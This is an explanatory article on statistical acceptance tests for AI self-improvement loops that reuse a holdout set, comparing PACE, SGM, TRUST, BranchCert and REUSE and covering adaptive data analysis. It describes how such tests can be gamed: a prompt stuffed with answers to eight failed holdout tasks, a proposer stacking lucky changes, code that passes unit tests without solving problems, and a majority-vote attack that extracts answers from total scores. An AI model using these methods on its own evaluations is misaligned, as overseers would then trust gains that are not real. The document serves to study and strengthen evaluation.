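# What statistical guarantees for repeatedly used test sets do not cover

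## How a test set is used repeatedly, and what a guarantee about it says

A holdout set is a collection of tasks that developers reserve for testing an AI system rather than building it. The tasks may be programming problems with unit tests, school mathematics questions with an answer key, or passages of text that a language model has to predict. In the textbook version, developers finish a system, score it once on the holdout set, and use the score to estimate how well the system will do on new tasks of the same kind. Hardt (2015) states in *The reusable holdout* that this estimate is accurate only when the system is independent of the holdout data.

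In practice, developers use the same test set repeatedly. Hardt's example was a company that checks every proposed improvement on an internal benchmark before deploying it. Each result influences what the engineers try next, which is then tested on the same tasks. This is called adaptive reuse, and it has intensified since AI agents began running such cycles by themselves. Statisticians have tests for this situation that come with a guarantee, usually of the form "a change that is no better than the present system has at most a 5% chance of replacing it." This holds under certain conditions, most of which concern things outside the statistics.

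### The loop

The system currently in use is the incumbent. A person or a program proposes a changed version, the candidate, which may have a new prompt, a new tool, different training settings or retrained weights. Both systems are run on the holdout set, and a verifier (the unit tests, the answer key, or another model acting as judge) marks each answer right or wrong. A rule then uses the marks to decide whether to promote the candidate, making it the new incumbent, or reject it and keep the old one. The process repeats with the next candidate. In *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study a batch version in which each round produces several edited copies of a program, compares them all with the same incumbent and keeps at most one.

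In a well-known example from early 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left a coding agent to improve the training code of a small language model. Kahn's *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (2026) reports that in two days the agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that sped up training. In this kind of loop, as *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026) describes it, the agent trains the model with the changed code for 300 seconds, measures the error on held-back text, and keeps the change only if the error is lower than the best so far. Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger model, and its training became 11% faster. The 20 changes therefore included real improvements, but this result doesn't show how many of them contributed to the speedup.

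### Why "keep it if the score rose" promotes noise

The same system can score differently each time it is tested. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a small difference early in a task can lead an agent to take a different approach. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues for agents to resolve, with unit tests to check the results. The best and worst runs of the same configuration differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. One agent, built on the model Qwen3-32B, resolved 21.4% of the issues in its worst run and 26.4% in its best, a difference of 25 issues. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model's output repeatable, did not eliminate the variation.

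A candidate that changes nothing scores higher than the incumbent about half the time, or slightly less often where ties are possible, because both scores come from the same distribution. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (2026), a paper on how to pay people for improvements to a shared record, tested this on a small language model with a change that only renamed a variable. The change passed 8 of 20 one-run checks against fresh runs of the baseline.

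Promoted candidates also look better than they are. A candidate gets through because its measured gain was high, a high measurement is partly luck, and so the average measured gain of the winners exceeds their average true gain. This is the winner's curse. *Who Moved the Frontier?* gives the size of the excess for normally distributed noise. Let μ be the true gain, s the standard deviation of the measured gain, and δ the margin by which a candidate has to win. The average measured gain of an accepted candidate is then

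μ + s · φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), with z = (δ − μ)/s,

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. For a useless candidate and a margin of zero the excess comes to about 0.8 s. It stays positive for every margin and every true gain, so real improvements suffer from it too. In a simulated stream of candidates, the measured gains of the accepted ones added up to more than twice the true total.

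Repeated testing gives a bad candidate more chances to be accepted. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a bad candidate with a one-in-four chance of acceptance on each of three independent attempts. The probability that it is accepted at least once is 1 − (3/4)³ = 37/64, or about 58%. A loop of several hundred rounds offers many more than three attempts.

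Records of actual runs are consistent with this. *Regimes* (2026) describes a loop that worked on LongMemEval, a test of long-term memory in chat assistants. In one run, the starting system already scored 88% on the tasks the loop was optimising for, and the loop still promoted five changes in a row. The middle ones were real improvements. The last two were as likely to hurt as to help, and they cut the final gain to one percentage point. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of AI agents on two kinds of research task, a contest to train a small language model faster and a set of chip-design problems. Of the experiments that the agents read as improvements, only 16% in the contest and 29% in chip design actually beat the run's best result so far. In the contest, rerunning one configuration shifted the result by more than most changes to the configuration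 did, and 194 of the 324 follow-up experiments built on a gain that did not exist. The agents judged their own results without a fixed acceptance rule, so the percentages are only a rough guide to what would be accepted under a formal rule of keeping any change that raised the score.

### True gain, measured gain and the tasks that count

Whether a promotion is a mistake usually depends on performance on the task distribution, the population of tasks from which the holdout set is assumed to be a random sample. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) write V(A) for the average score of system A over that population. The true improvement of candidate B over incumbent A is V(B) − V(A). The measured improvement is the same difference averaged over the few hundred or few thousand tasks in the holdout set. A promotion is false if the candidate's true improvement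 is zero or negative. Promoting a candidate that only renames a variable is therefore a false promotion, although it does no harm.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates two reasons a measured score can differ from the true one. Prediction noise is the randomness in a system's answers to a given question. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, since the candidate might have scored lower on another sample. Reruns reduce only the prediction noise. For example, the loop described in *AutoScientists* (2026) accepts a small gain only if a second run with a new random seed also beats the incumbent. This check keeps out lucky runs, but it cannot detect whether the questions happened to favour the candidate.

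Comparing the two systems task by task helps a good deal with the second problem. On most tasks both systems succeed or both fail, and these ties don't show which is better. The remaining tasks are the n₊ that only the candidate solved and the n₋ that only the incumbent solved. The measured improvement over all n tasks is (n₊ − n₋)/n.

Suppose the incumbent solves 120 of 200 tasks (60%) and the candidate solves 124 (62%). These scores could arise in very different ways. If the candidate solved everything the incumbent did and four tasks more, the equivalent result for a fair coin is four heads in four tosses, which happens one time in 16. If the systems disagreed on 64 tasks and split them 34 to 30 in the candidate's favor, the equivalent is at least 34 heads in 64 tosses, which happens about 35% of the time. Real comparisons can be even closer. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*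 (2026) reports that a Mistral model and Llama 3 8B differed on 241 questions in Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, with a net difference of one.

Let p₊ be the chance that only the candidate solves a random task, and p₋ the chance that only the incumbent does. The true improvement is p₊ − p₋. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, p₊ is at most p₋, so on a task where the two systems differ, the candidate wins with probability at most one half. This is why a fair coin is the right comparison. The bound holds regardless of how hard the tasks are or how often the systems agree.

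A test needs an error level, α, which is the largest chance its users will accept of promoting a candidate that is no better. It is usually set at 5%. The simplest test fixes the number of tasks beforehand, runs both systems on all of them, and promotes the candidate if a fair coin would do at least as well less than 5% of the time. This test's weakness is that nobody may look at the results early. A developer who checks after every ten tasks and stops at the first passing result gets many chances to promote a candidate that is no better, each at about 5%. This habit is old and widespread. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, cite an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted to deciding whether to collect more data after looking at whether the results were significant.

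### An e-process, step by step

The way out is a measure of evidence that allows for constant looking. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on the candidate, at even odds, each time the two systems differ on a task. The version that ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, uses for self-modifying agents stakes half the money each time:

1. Set E = 1.
2. Run the incumbent and the candidate on the next task. If both solve it or both fail, go on to another.
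3. If only the candidate solved it, multiply E by 1.5. If only the incumbent solved it, multiply E by 0.5.
4. If E has reached 20, promote the candidate and stop. If the tasks run out first, keep the incumbent.

The threshold is 1/α, which is 20 for an error level of 5%. Each win multiplies E by 1.5, and a loss lowers it sharply. If a candidate wins every disagreement, E reaches 17.1 after seven wins and 1.5⁸ = 25.6 after eight. Eight straight wins are therefore enough to cross the threshold, whether they come in the first eight tasks or are spread over 300.

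| Tasks only the incumbent solved | Wins the candidate needs to reach 20 | Value of E at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 25.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 28.8 |
| 2 | 11 | 21.6 |
| 5 | 16 | 20.5 |
| 10 | 25 | 24.7 |

In the earlier example, the candidate with a record of 4 to 0 is at 5.1, and the one with a record of 34 to 30 is close to zero.

The threshold of 20 ensures that a candidate no better than the incumbent has at most a 5% chance of reaching it. If the candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent, each disagreement is a fair bet, and the average multiplier is ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.5 = 1. If the candidate is worse, the average is below 1. In either case the gambler cannot expect to gain, whatever the plan for stopping, so the expected money at the end is at most 1. If the gambler plans to stop on reaching 20 and succeeds with probability p, success contributes at least 20p to that expectation,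 so 20p is at most 1 and p is at most 5%.

This is Ville's inequality, which the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. In symbols, with Eₜ for the value after t disagreements and a candidate that is no better,

Pr(Eₜ ≥ 1/α for some t) ≤ α.

*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) puts the bound in terms of betting: the chance of ever doubling one's money in a sequence of fair bets is at most 50%. Because the bound covers the whole path of E, a developer can check E after every task and stop at any point. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid. An e-process, as *Betting on Bets* (2026) defines it, is any non-negative running measure with the property that the argument used, which is that its expected value is at most 1 at every possible stopping time if the hypothesis under test is true. Here the hypothesis is that the candidate is no better. The true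 error rate is a little under 5%, because E jumps past the threshold and never lands exactly on it.

The inequality limits false positives, but it doesn't limit how often a real improvement fails to reach 20, which depends on the stake. If a candidate wins 60% of the disagreements and the gambler stakes half the money each time, E tends to shrink in the long run, since 1.5 to the power 0.6 times 0.5 to the power 0.4 is about 0.97. With a stake of one fifth (multipliers of 1.2 and 0.8), E tends to grow and typically needs about 150 disagreements to reach 20. Ramdas and colleagues recommend the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of the money, which for this candidate is exactly one fifth. The 5% bound holds for any stake, provided the gambler fixes it before seeing the outcome of the bet.

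### What the 5% refers to

The error level limits the probability that a test promotes a given candidate that is no better. The share of promotions that are false can be much higher. If 10 of 100 candidates are real improvements, and a test with a 5% error level detects half of those, it promotes on average 5 good candidates and up to 4.5 useless ones. Nearly half of all promotions could then be false even though every test performs as it should.

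A false promotion, which concerns a whole system, also differs from a false accept, in which the verifier marks a single wrong answer right. Either can occur without the other. With a perfect verifier, a useless candidate may still win eight disagreements by luck. If a verifier wrongly passes both systems on the same tasks, those tasks are ties and drop out of the count. Verifier errors distort the count when they favour one system. Suppose a candidate's code passes the unit tests on eight tasks without solving the problems, and the incumbent's code fails the tests on the same eight. E rises to 25.6, just as it would for eight real solutions.

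*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) recommends capping the false-accept rate, on the ground that only false accepts let a worse change through. This is too narrow for paired comparisons, where false rejects can also favor the candidate. If the verifier marks the incumbent's right answer wrong and passes the candidate's answer, the candidate wins that comparison.

The arithmetic of the e-process starts from a string of wins and losses and is the same wherever the string comes from. For the sentence "a candidate that is no better has at most a 5% chance of promotion" to hold for the work that the system will actually do, five further things have to be true:

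- The verifier marks right answers right and wrong answers wrong, for the incumbent and the candidate alike.
- The holdout tasks did not shape the candidate, which rules out exposed items, meaning tasks whose text, answer or individual result has reached the system or its developers.
- The developers control what the loop reports back after each test (Sun and colleagues allow nothing except the decision itself), because even total scores can give answers away.
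- The tasks that the system meets in use come from the same task distribution as the holdout set.
- Every score lies between a known minimum and a known maximum, as right-or-wrong marks do automatically and measures such as cost or running time may not.

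## What the acceptance tests prove: one decision, a whole run, or one table of scores

The betting test in the previous section limits the chance of promoting a given candidate that is no better than the incumbent. A loop makes hundreds of such decisions, and each promoted change stays in the system while later changes build on it. In 2025 and 2026, several groups published acceptance tests for such loops, most of them with proofs. Many use a 5% error level, but it applies to different events in different tests, and the proofs make different assumptions about reusing the tasks.

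### One candidate at a time

ZayxShawn proves the 5% bound for PACE separately for each candidate. The proof assumes that a useless candidate wins each disagreement with probability at most one half, given all the earlier outcomes.

The theorem doesn't cover a whole run. Over 100 useless candidates, its bound permits five false promotions on average. ZayxShawn acknowledges this and treats the effect of reusing the same tasks across rounds as an empirical question.

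ZayxShawn gives two reasons for leaving out a correction for the number of rounds: it requires knowing the number of tests in advance, and it uses up the error budget so fast that the loop misses real gains. The second is a real drawback, and in ZayxShawn's experiments a version with such a correction sometimes missed the one large improvement available. The first applies only when the error budget is split evenly across rounds. A developer can instead give round t a fraction 1/[t(t+1)] of the 5% budget, which is 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. These fractions add up to one over an endless run, so the developer doesn't have to decide in advance when to stop.

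### A prompt with eight answers in it

Reusing the holdout tasks causes a more basic problem than the number of tests. Suppose an agent can see which holdout tasks the incumbent prompt failed and the correct answers to them. It proposes a candidate that is the incumbent prompt with the answers to eight of those tasks added at the end. The candidate wins those eight tasks and behaves like the incumbent on all the others. Eight straight wins are enough to pass, so PACE promotes the candidate. The true gain is zero because the eight answers don't help on new tasks.

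Ville's inequality is still correct, but its premise is false here. When developers choose a candidate before anyone draws the holdout tasks, a useless candidate wins a disagreement at most half the time. This candidate was certain to win all eight disagreements because the agent wrote it to fit those tasks. The same thing can happen without any intent to cheat, for example when a prompt optimiser adds a rule for each failed task and the rules fit only those tasks.

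A stricter error level only raises the number of answers required. Splitting 5% evenly over 100 rounds leaves 0.05% for each test. At that level, the coin-tossing test passes after 11 straight wins, and at one in a million it passes after 20. Most holdout sets contain at least 20 tasks that the incumbent fails.

### One error budget for a whole run

*SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits the chance of even one harmful promotion in a run. Wu and colleagues argue that this is the right target because promotions are permanent, so a single bad one can lower performance in every later round. SGM stands for Statistical Gödel Machine, after the Gödel machine, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's idea for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can supply such proofs for a noisy learning system, so SGM uses a statistical test instead.

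Their method treats the error level as a budget. If the test in round t has error level δₜ, the chance that at least one test in the run errs is at most the sum of all the δₜ. An even schedule over 100 rounds gives each round 0.05%. A harmonic schedule makes δₜ proportional to 1/t, so it falls from about 1% in the first round to about 0.01% in the last. Wu and colleagues also propose a version in which a candidate uses part of the budget only if it passes a low-compute screening and goes on to a full confirmation with separate random seeds.

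Adding up the errors this way is valid even if the rounds depend on each other, as long as each individual test is valid. The test in round 40 must have the stated error rate for the candidate that arrives in that round, which the proposer may have written after seeing the results of the 39 earlier rounds. Fresh tasks or fresh training runs would ensure this, but a reused holdout set doesn't, and Sun and colleagues raise this objection to both PACE and SGM.

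Another problem is that the default version in the 2025 text keeps one stock of money for the entire run, so each candidate starts with whatever the previous one left. It promotes a candidate whenever the total is at least 1/δ, but the guarantee for that threshold holds only while every candidate so far has been useless. Once a real improvement has raised the total past the threshold, the next candidate starts above it and could be promoted on a tie. The remedy is to start every candidate at 1 and use the threshold 1/δₜ for its round.

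*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on SGM's test. The language model stays fixed while a controller edits the prompts and tools around it. Every round produces a certificate, an audit record of the decision and how much of the error budget it used. Sengupta adds a correction for the way an agent's updates change the data it meets, but derives no new bounds. Sengupta calls it an "open conjecture" whether the borrowed bounds still hold in a loop that generates its own data. Sengupta left the test for edits out of the live runs on software issues because it took too long.

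Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, prove a guarantee for a whole run, provided that developers refresh the reference data after every adoption. Their rule separates tasks the incumbent fails from tasks it solves. It adopts a change only if the gain on the first group outweighs the largest loss the rule tolerates on the second, after allowing for measurement error. The amount left over is that change's guaranteed minimum gain. If the error probabilities of all the steps add up to at most 5%, then with 95% probability the final system beats the first by at least the sum of these minimum gains.

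### A limit on the share of bad promotions

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) offers a test called TRUST for developers who would accept a few bad changes among many good ones. Let R be the number of promotions in a run, and F the number of those that lower the true score by at least a tolerance ε. TRUST keeps the expected value of the proportion F/R at or below a chosen level q, counting it as zero if there are no promotions.

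TRUST divides q into shares, one for each round. After r promotions, it tests a candidate whose round has share c at an error level of c × (r + 1), up to a cap. Gao and colleagues divide q = 0.30 equally over 30 rounds, so each share is 0.01. The error level for the first candidate is therefore 1%, and its E has to reach 100. After four promotions, the level is 5% and the threshold is 20.

This works because a bad promotion that comes after r others can make up at most 1/(r + 1) of the final list. It happens with probability at most c × (r + 1), so it adds at most c to the expected proportion of bad promotions. The charges add up to at most q, so the expected proportion is also at most q. TRUST also lets a language model move larger charges to candidates that look promising. If the model chooses badly, some of the budget is wasted, but the bound still holds because the total stays the same.

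In the experiments the tolerance ε is 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, so promoting a change that lowers the score by 0.09 does not count as an error under the guarantee. A run could promote five such changes in a row and still have a false share of zero.

Gao and colleagues handle reuse by assuming that reused tasks inflate a bad candidate's score difference by at most a constant β. They define β after rescaling score differences to run from 0 to 1, which halves them. The test then raises its threshold by β times the chance that the next task is reused. The user chooses β, and Gao and colleagues don't say how to find the right value from data. Their setting of 0.01 corresponds to two points of measured improvement. In a pool of 200 tasks, a prompt containing the answers to eight of them can gain up to four points, twice what this setting allows, and the proof then no longer applies.

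### One table of scores

Wang and colleagues prove a narrower guarantee that requires no assumption about where the candidates came from. Their method, BranchCert, decides the batch rounds described earlier. Running the incumbent and all the candidates on every task would produce a complete table of right and wrong marks. BranchCert fills in part of this table, then names a candidate that meets the required improvement, concludes that none does, or reports that its budget ran out. Each of the first two verdicts has a probability of at most α/2 of being wrong, meaning that the complete table would contradict it.

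Arithmetic decides some rounds early. Suppose there are 500 tasks, and a candidate trails the incumbent by 41 after both have attempted 460 of them. The candidate would finish one behind even if it won all 40 remaining tasks, so there is no need to run them. BranchCert can stop sooner because it goes through the tasks in random order. The part it has read is a random sample of the table, so it can bet on the unread part much as the e-process does. In recorded loops, it needed to read about a fifth of the table on average.

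The only randomness in this guarantee comes from shuffling the tasks. The method requires that a score not depend on the order in which the systems run, that any predictions based on earlier rounds be fixed before the shuffle, and that the error levels of the rounds add up to α. Under these conditions, the guarantee holds regardless of who has seen the tasks. BranchCert would correctly approve the prompt with eight answers, because that prompt beats the incumbent on that table.

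A developer who ran both systems on every task and kept the higher scorer would never make an error in this sense. The table also stores only one run per task, so a candidate that merely renames a variable counts as an improvement if it has a lucky run. BranchCert reduces the work of evaluation but does not show how either system would do on other tasks.

### Counting the possible histories

REUSE, the test proposed by Sun and colleagues, gives a guarantee about performance on the task distribution that covers a whole run with one fixed holdout set. The guarantee assumes that the holdout tasks are a random sample, independent of the starting system, the development data and any randomness in the proposer. It also assumes that the holdout set influences later candidates only through the promotion decisions. The proposer can otherwise be any program, and it can receive unlimited feedback from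 separate development tasks.

The second assumption is easy to break by accident. An agent learns more than the decision if it can see how long an evaluation took or how many tasks a test used before it stopped.

Decision-only feedback helps because the proposer always responds to the same past decisions with the same candidate if everything except the holdout tasks is fixed, including the starting system, the development data and the random seeds. In a loop with one candidate per round, there are four possible histories before round 3, since each of the first two candidates was either promoted or rejected. For each history, the incumbent and the next candidate are determined before anyone draws a holdout task, so the fair-coin argument applies to the comparison between them.

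The actual run follows only one of these histories, and the holdout tasks determine which. But if the tests for all the histories are correct at the same time, the test that is actually run is correct too. So it's enough to divide the error budget among all the comparisons that could arise.

Suppose each round has K candidates and there have been p promotions before round t. Those promotions could have occurred in C(t−1, p) different sets of rounds, where C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to choose p rounds out of t−1. Each promotion could have picked any of K candidates, which gives C(t−1, p) × Kᵖ histories. With K candidates to test now, the number of possible comparisons is C(t−1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹. REUSE gives each one the budget

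δ(t, p) = α · wₜ · vₚ / (C(t−1, p) · Kᵖ⁺¹),

with wₜ = 1/[t(t+1)] and vₚ = 1/[(p+1)(p+2)].

Multiplying this budget by the number of comparisons leaves α · wₜ · vₚ. The weights wₜ sum to one over all rounds, as do the weights vₚ over all promotion counts, so the total is at most α. With α = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that every promotion in the run is a true improvement.

Now take round 10 of a loop that tests one candidate at a time and has made two promotions. There are C(9, 2) = 36 possible histories with two promotions. The weights are w₁₀ = 1/110 and v₂ = 1/12. The budget is therefore

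0.05 / (110 × 12 × 36) = 0.05 / 47,520,

or about one in a million. Grouping histories by the number of promotions keeps the count down, because nine decisions have 512 possible histories altogether.

### How large a gain the test can detect

Sun and colleagues use half of each budget for the promotion test and the other half for a lower limit on the size of the gain. The sum of these limits is a certified minimum for the run's total progress. Let L = ln(2/δ), which is about 14.5 in the example, and let M be the number of tasks on which the two systems differ. A candidate is sure to pass if its lead, n₊ − n₋, is at least √(2LM).

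If the systems differ on a fraction d of all tasks, M is close to d × n in a holdout set of n tasks. A true improvement of Δ produces a lead of about n × Δ. Setting this equal to √(2L · d · n) gives the minimum detectable gain,

Δ_min = √(2dL/n).

With d = 0.1, this is 3.8 percentage points for 2,000 tasks and 1.7 points for 10,000. Sun and colleagues prove that with large holdout sets, a candidate whose lead is clearly above Δ_min almost always passes, and one whose lead is clearly below it almost never does. The proof assumes that each pair of systems is fixed independently of the holdout tasks and that L grows faster than ln n but more slowly than n. For 2,000 tasks, the formula slightly overstates the lead needed. With 200 disagreements, the exact test passes at 135 wins to 65, a lead of 3.5 points.

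The requirement becomes tougher as the run goes on. These values are for one candidate per round, α = 0.05 and systems that differ on 10% of tasks:

| Round | Promotions so far | Possible histories | Detectable gain, 2,000 tasks | Detectable gain, 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.3 points | 1.0 points |
| 10 | 2 | 36 | 3.8 points | 1.7 points |
| 200 | 3 | 1.3 million | 5.6 points | 2.5 points |
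| 200 | 10 | about 2 × 10¹⁶ | 7.5 points | 3.4 points |

The smallest gain that a holdout set can detect depends heavily on the number of past promotions. At round 200, going from three promotions to ten raises it by almost two points for a holdout set of 2,000 tasks.

This caution is warranted even though each decision reveals little, because Sun and colleagues construct a proposer that exploits the decisions alone. Each of the proposer's candidates combines a small real gain with a neutral change, which helps on some tasks, hurts on others and has no effect on average. The proposer sets the size of the gain so that the candidate passes only if the neutral change happens to help on the holdout tasks. Every promotion therefore identifies a neutral change that helps on this particular set by chance.

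After enough promotions, the proposer applies all the lucky changes a second time, in a single candidate with no true gain. Because luck adds up faster than noise, nine changes that are each lucky by two standard errors produce a candidate lucky by 2 × √9 = 6 standard errors. A test whose bar rises too slowly with the number of promotions will eventually accept such a candidate. To a first approximation, the rise needed to stop it is the same as the one from counting histories. The construction uses graded scores and one class of threshold tests, so it doesn't prove that every test on pass/fail marks needs to be as strict.

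The five guarantees compare as follows:

| Test | What the error level limits | What it requires when tasks are reused |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | The chance of promoting a given candidate that is no better | A candidate that is no better wins each disagreement at most half the time; the theorem doesn't cover reuse across rounds |
| SGM | The chance of any harmful promotion in a run | A valid test in every round, which fresh data would provide |
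| TRUST | The expected share of promotions that lose at least ε | Reuse flatters bad candidates by no more than β |
| BranchCert | The chance of a verdict that the complete score table would contradict | A random reading order; exposure of the tasks is irrelevant |
| REUSE | The chance of any promotion in a run without a true gain | Later candidates depend on the holdout set only through the decisions |

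### What strictness costs in missed improvements

A candidate that won 113 to 87 on the same 200 disagreements would pass a single test at the 5% level. Its lead would be 1.3 points, compared with 3.5 points for REUSE in round 10. To detect a 1.3-point lead at the stricter level, the developers would need about 14,000 tasks instead of 2,000.

The choice of test matters as much as the size of the error budget. One of SGM's options uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages of scores with a known range. Wu and colleagues point out that it doesn't account for how much the scores vary. On pass/fail tasks, ties don't reduce the lead it requires, which is larger than √(2dL/n) by a factor of 1/√d, or about 3.2 if the systems differ on 10% of tasks. In that case, with 2,000 tasks and a 5% error budget split evenly over 200 rounds, Hoeffding's inequality requires a lead of 9.1 points,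 while the bound based on disagreements requires 2.9.

This helps explain why run-wide tests can stop a loop from making progress. Gao and colleagues tried two versions of SGM, one based on Hoeffding's inequality. Together, the two versions accepted three changes in 60 runs of 30 rounds each.

Cai and colleagues find that their rule stops accepting candidates once the incumbent's score reaches a ceiling. The rule counts the full tolerated loss on solved tasks as if it had happened, and when the incumbent is good, the possible gain on the remaining tasks may be too small to outweigh that loss. Suppose the incumbent solves 90% of tasks, the rule tolerates an average change of five points on those tasks, and measurement errors come to six points. The ceiling is then 1 − 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.06, or 89.5%. The incumbent is already above it, so the rule would reject even a perfect candidate. Cai and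 colleagues propose a second rule that allows progress beyond this point by measuring each candidate's actual losses.

The most pessimistic result concerns very long runs. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) studies gates that accept or reject changes to a system under a fixed total risk, which is the sum, over all steps, of the probability of accepting a harmful change. Scrivens calculates that a gate with a total risk of 1 spread over a million steps can accept at most about 87 good changes, even if every proposal is good.

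That number comes from a simple model. The gate uses one measurement per change, which is normally distributed for harmful changes and shifted up by one standard deviation for good ones. A risk of one in a million per step sets the threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the harmful average. A good change exceeds it with a probability of about 0.000087, so about 87 in a million are accepted. A total risk of 0.05, which is closer to what the other tests guarantee, would reduce this to about eight.

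Scrivens also proves that in an endless run, the gate accepts a finite expected number of good changes if the risk per step falls at least as fast as 1/nᵖ for some p greater than 1. Improvement then eventually stops. REUSE's round weights fall at about 1/t², which is fast enough. The theorem assumes that the measurements of good and harmful changes overlap and that their distributions stay the same. It doesn't cover schedules that fall more slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n), although the ceiling for a finite number of steps still applies to them. A gate that can prove a change safe avoids both limits.

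For a loop with a holdout set, the important assumption is that the evidence for each decision never improves. Measuring with 25 times as many tasks would separate good changes from harmful ones by five standard deviations instead of one, and the same bar of 4.75 would then let through about 60% of the good changes. Scrivens's figure therefore applies when developers keep running the loop without enlarging the test.

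Developers can also test fewer, larger changes. In Sun and colleagues' experiments with 2,000 holdout tasks, REUSE ended with a gain of 7.02 points and an even split of the error budget with 2.35, although REUSE's error levels soon become the stricter of the two. This is partly because REUSE tested only candidates that had already done well on development data, while the other method tested up to eight unscreened candidates in every round. In round 10 of the earlier example, four separate improvements of one point each would probably all fail. Combined into one candidate, they add up to four points, just above the detectable gain if the two systems still differ on about 10% of tasks. The guarantee then applies to the combination as a whole, which could include a harmful edit.

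## How much a test set leaks through its total scores

REUSE's guarantee requires that later candidates depend on the holdout set only through the promotion decisions. In most loops, the developer or the agent also sees the total score after every test. Someone who collects enough totals can work out the answers, even though each total covers thousands of tasks and doesn't show which ones the system solved.

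The simplest way to recover a test's answers from total scores is to change one answer at a time. On a test of n yes/no questions, each change raises or lowers the total by one, which reveals the right answer, so n + 1 submissions are enough to learn all of them. Rounding the published score prevents this, but it doesn't prevent a less obvious method that works by majority vote.

### Scoring 60% on random labels

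Imagine a test of 10,000 yes/no questions whose correct answers come from coin tosses, so that no system can truly do better than 50%. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack on such a test that uses only total scores. The version below follows the code in Hardt (2017), *Climbing a shaky ladder*, which makes use of every submission:

1. Fill in k answer sheets at random and submit each one.
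2. Reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below half, so that a sheet with 49.3% becomes one with 50.7%.
3. For each question, take the majority answer across the k sheets, and submit the result.

The score of a random sheet is roughly normal, with mean ½ and standard deviation 1/(2√n). After step 2, every sheet scores at least ½, and the scores average √(2/π) standard deviations above ½, or 1/√(2πn). For 10,000 questions that is 0.4 percentage points. Each sheet is therefore right on any given question with probability ½ + 1/√(2πn).

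The k votes on one question are independent of each other. On average, the number of right votes exceeds k/2 by k/√(2πn), and its standard deviation is about √k/2. Dividing one by the other gives √(2k/(πn)), so the majority is right with probability Φ(√(2k/(πn))), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. For small x, Φ(x) is about ½ + x/√(2π), which gives

apparent accuracy ≈ ½ + √(k/n)/π.

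With n = 10,000 and k = 1,000, this is 60%, but the same procedure scores 50% on new questions. Picking the best of the 1,000 random sheets would give about 51.6%, so most of the excess over 50% comes from combining the results.

The attacker can do slightly better by giving more weight to sheets with more extreme scores. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, prove that such a weighted vote is the best possible among attacks that submit random sheets and treat each question separately. In the example it would reach about 62%. The attacker doesn't need to see the questions either, because they can submit a program that turns the text of any question into an arbitrary yes or no.

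Coarser scores offer little protection. If the organisers round every score to the nearest whole percentage point, about two thirds of the random sheets come back as exactly 50%, and the attacker discards them. The remaining third are the most informative, and their majority vote scores about 61%. Blum and Hardt point out that Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, rounded its scores to about five decimal places, which is far too fine to stop the attack on any data set of realistic size.

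### Questions fixed in advance and questions that adapt

The study of this problem is called adaptive data analysis. A "question" here is anything whose answer is an average over the task distribution, such as the accuracy of one candidate, and the holdout set supplies an estimate. If someone writes down k questions before anyone draws the n tasks, the probability that any estimate is off by more than ε is at most

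2k · exp(−2ε²n).

With 10,000 tasks, this allows 1.6 million questions with a 95% probability that every estimate is within three points of the truth. With 20,000 tasks, it allows about 100 trillion. The number of questions allowed grows exponentially with the number of tasks.

The formula fails for questions that depend on earlier answers. In the majority-vote attack, the first 1,000 sheets are random and their scores are accurate to within a couple of points. Only the last sheet uses the earlier scores, and its score is wrong by ten points. The error grows as √(k/n), so a test set that reports plain averages stays accurate only for a number of adaptive questions proportional to n.

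In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) prove that adding independent random noise to each answer allows about n² adaptive questions to be answered reliably, up from about n. Their proof uses differential privacy, a standard developed to protect personal data. A procedure is differentially private if replacing any one record hardly changes the probability of any output. Overfitting requires information about the particular tasks in the set, and the noise hides that information. The protection holds whatever the developer does with the answers afterwards, including using them to choose new questions.

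Suppose the organisers in the example add noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points to every score, three times the natural spread of the random sheets. The attack then reaches only about 53% with 1,000 submissions, and it needs ten times as many to get back to 60%. Hardt (2017) found in simulations that noise of this relative size mostly neutralises the attack. However, it also prevents honest developers from seeing improvements much smaller than the noise.

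### Why efficient methods stop at about n²

Dwork and colleagues also describe a method that answers exponentially many adaptive questions, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of attributes that describe a task. *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard* (Hardt and Ullman, 2014) showed that no efficient method can answer about n³ adaptive questions accurately in the worst case. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2014) lowered that limit to about n², which matches the number of questions that can be answered accurately by adding noise.

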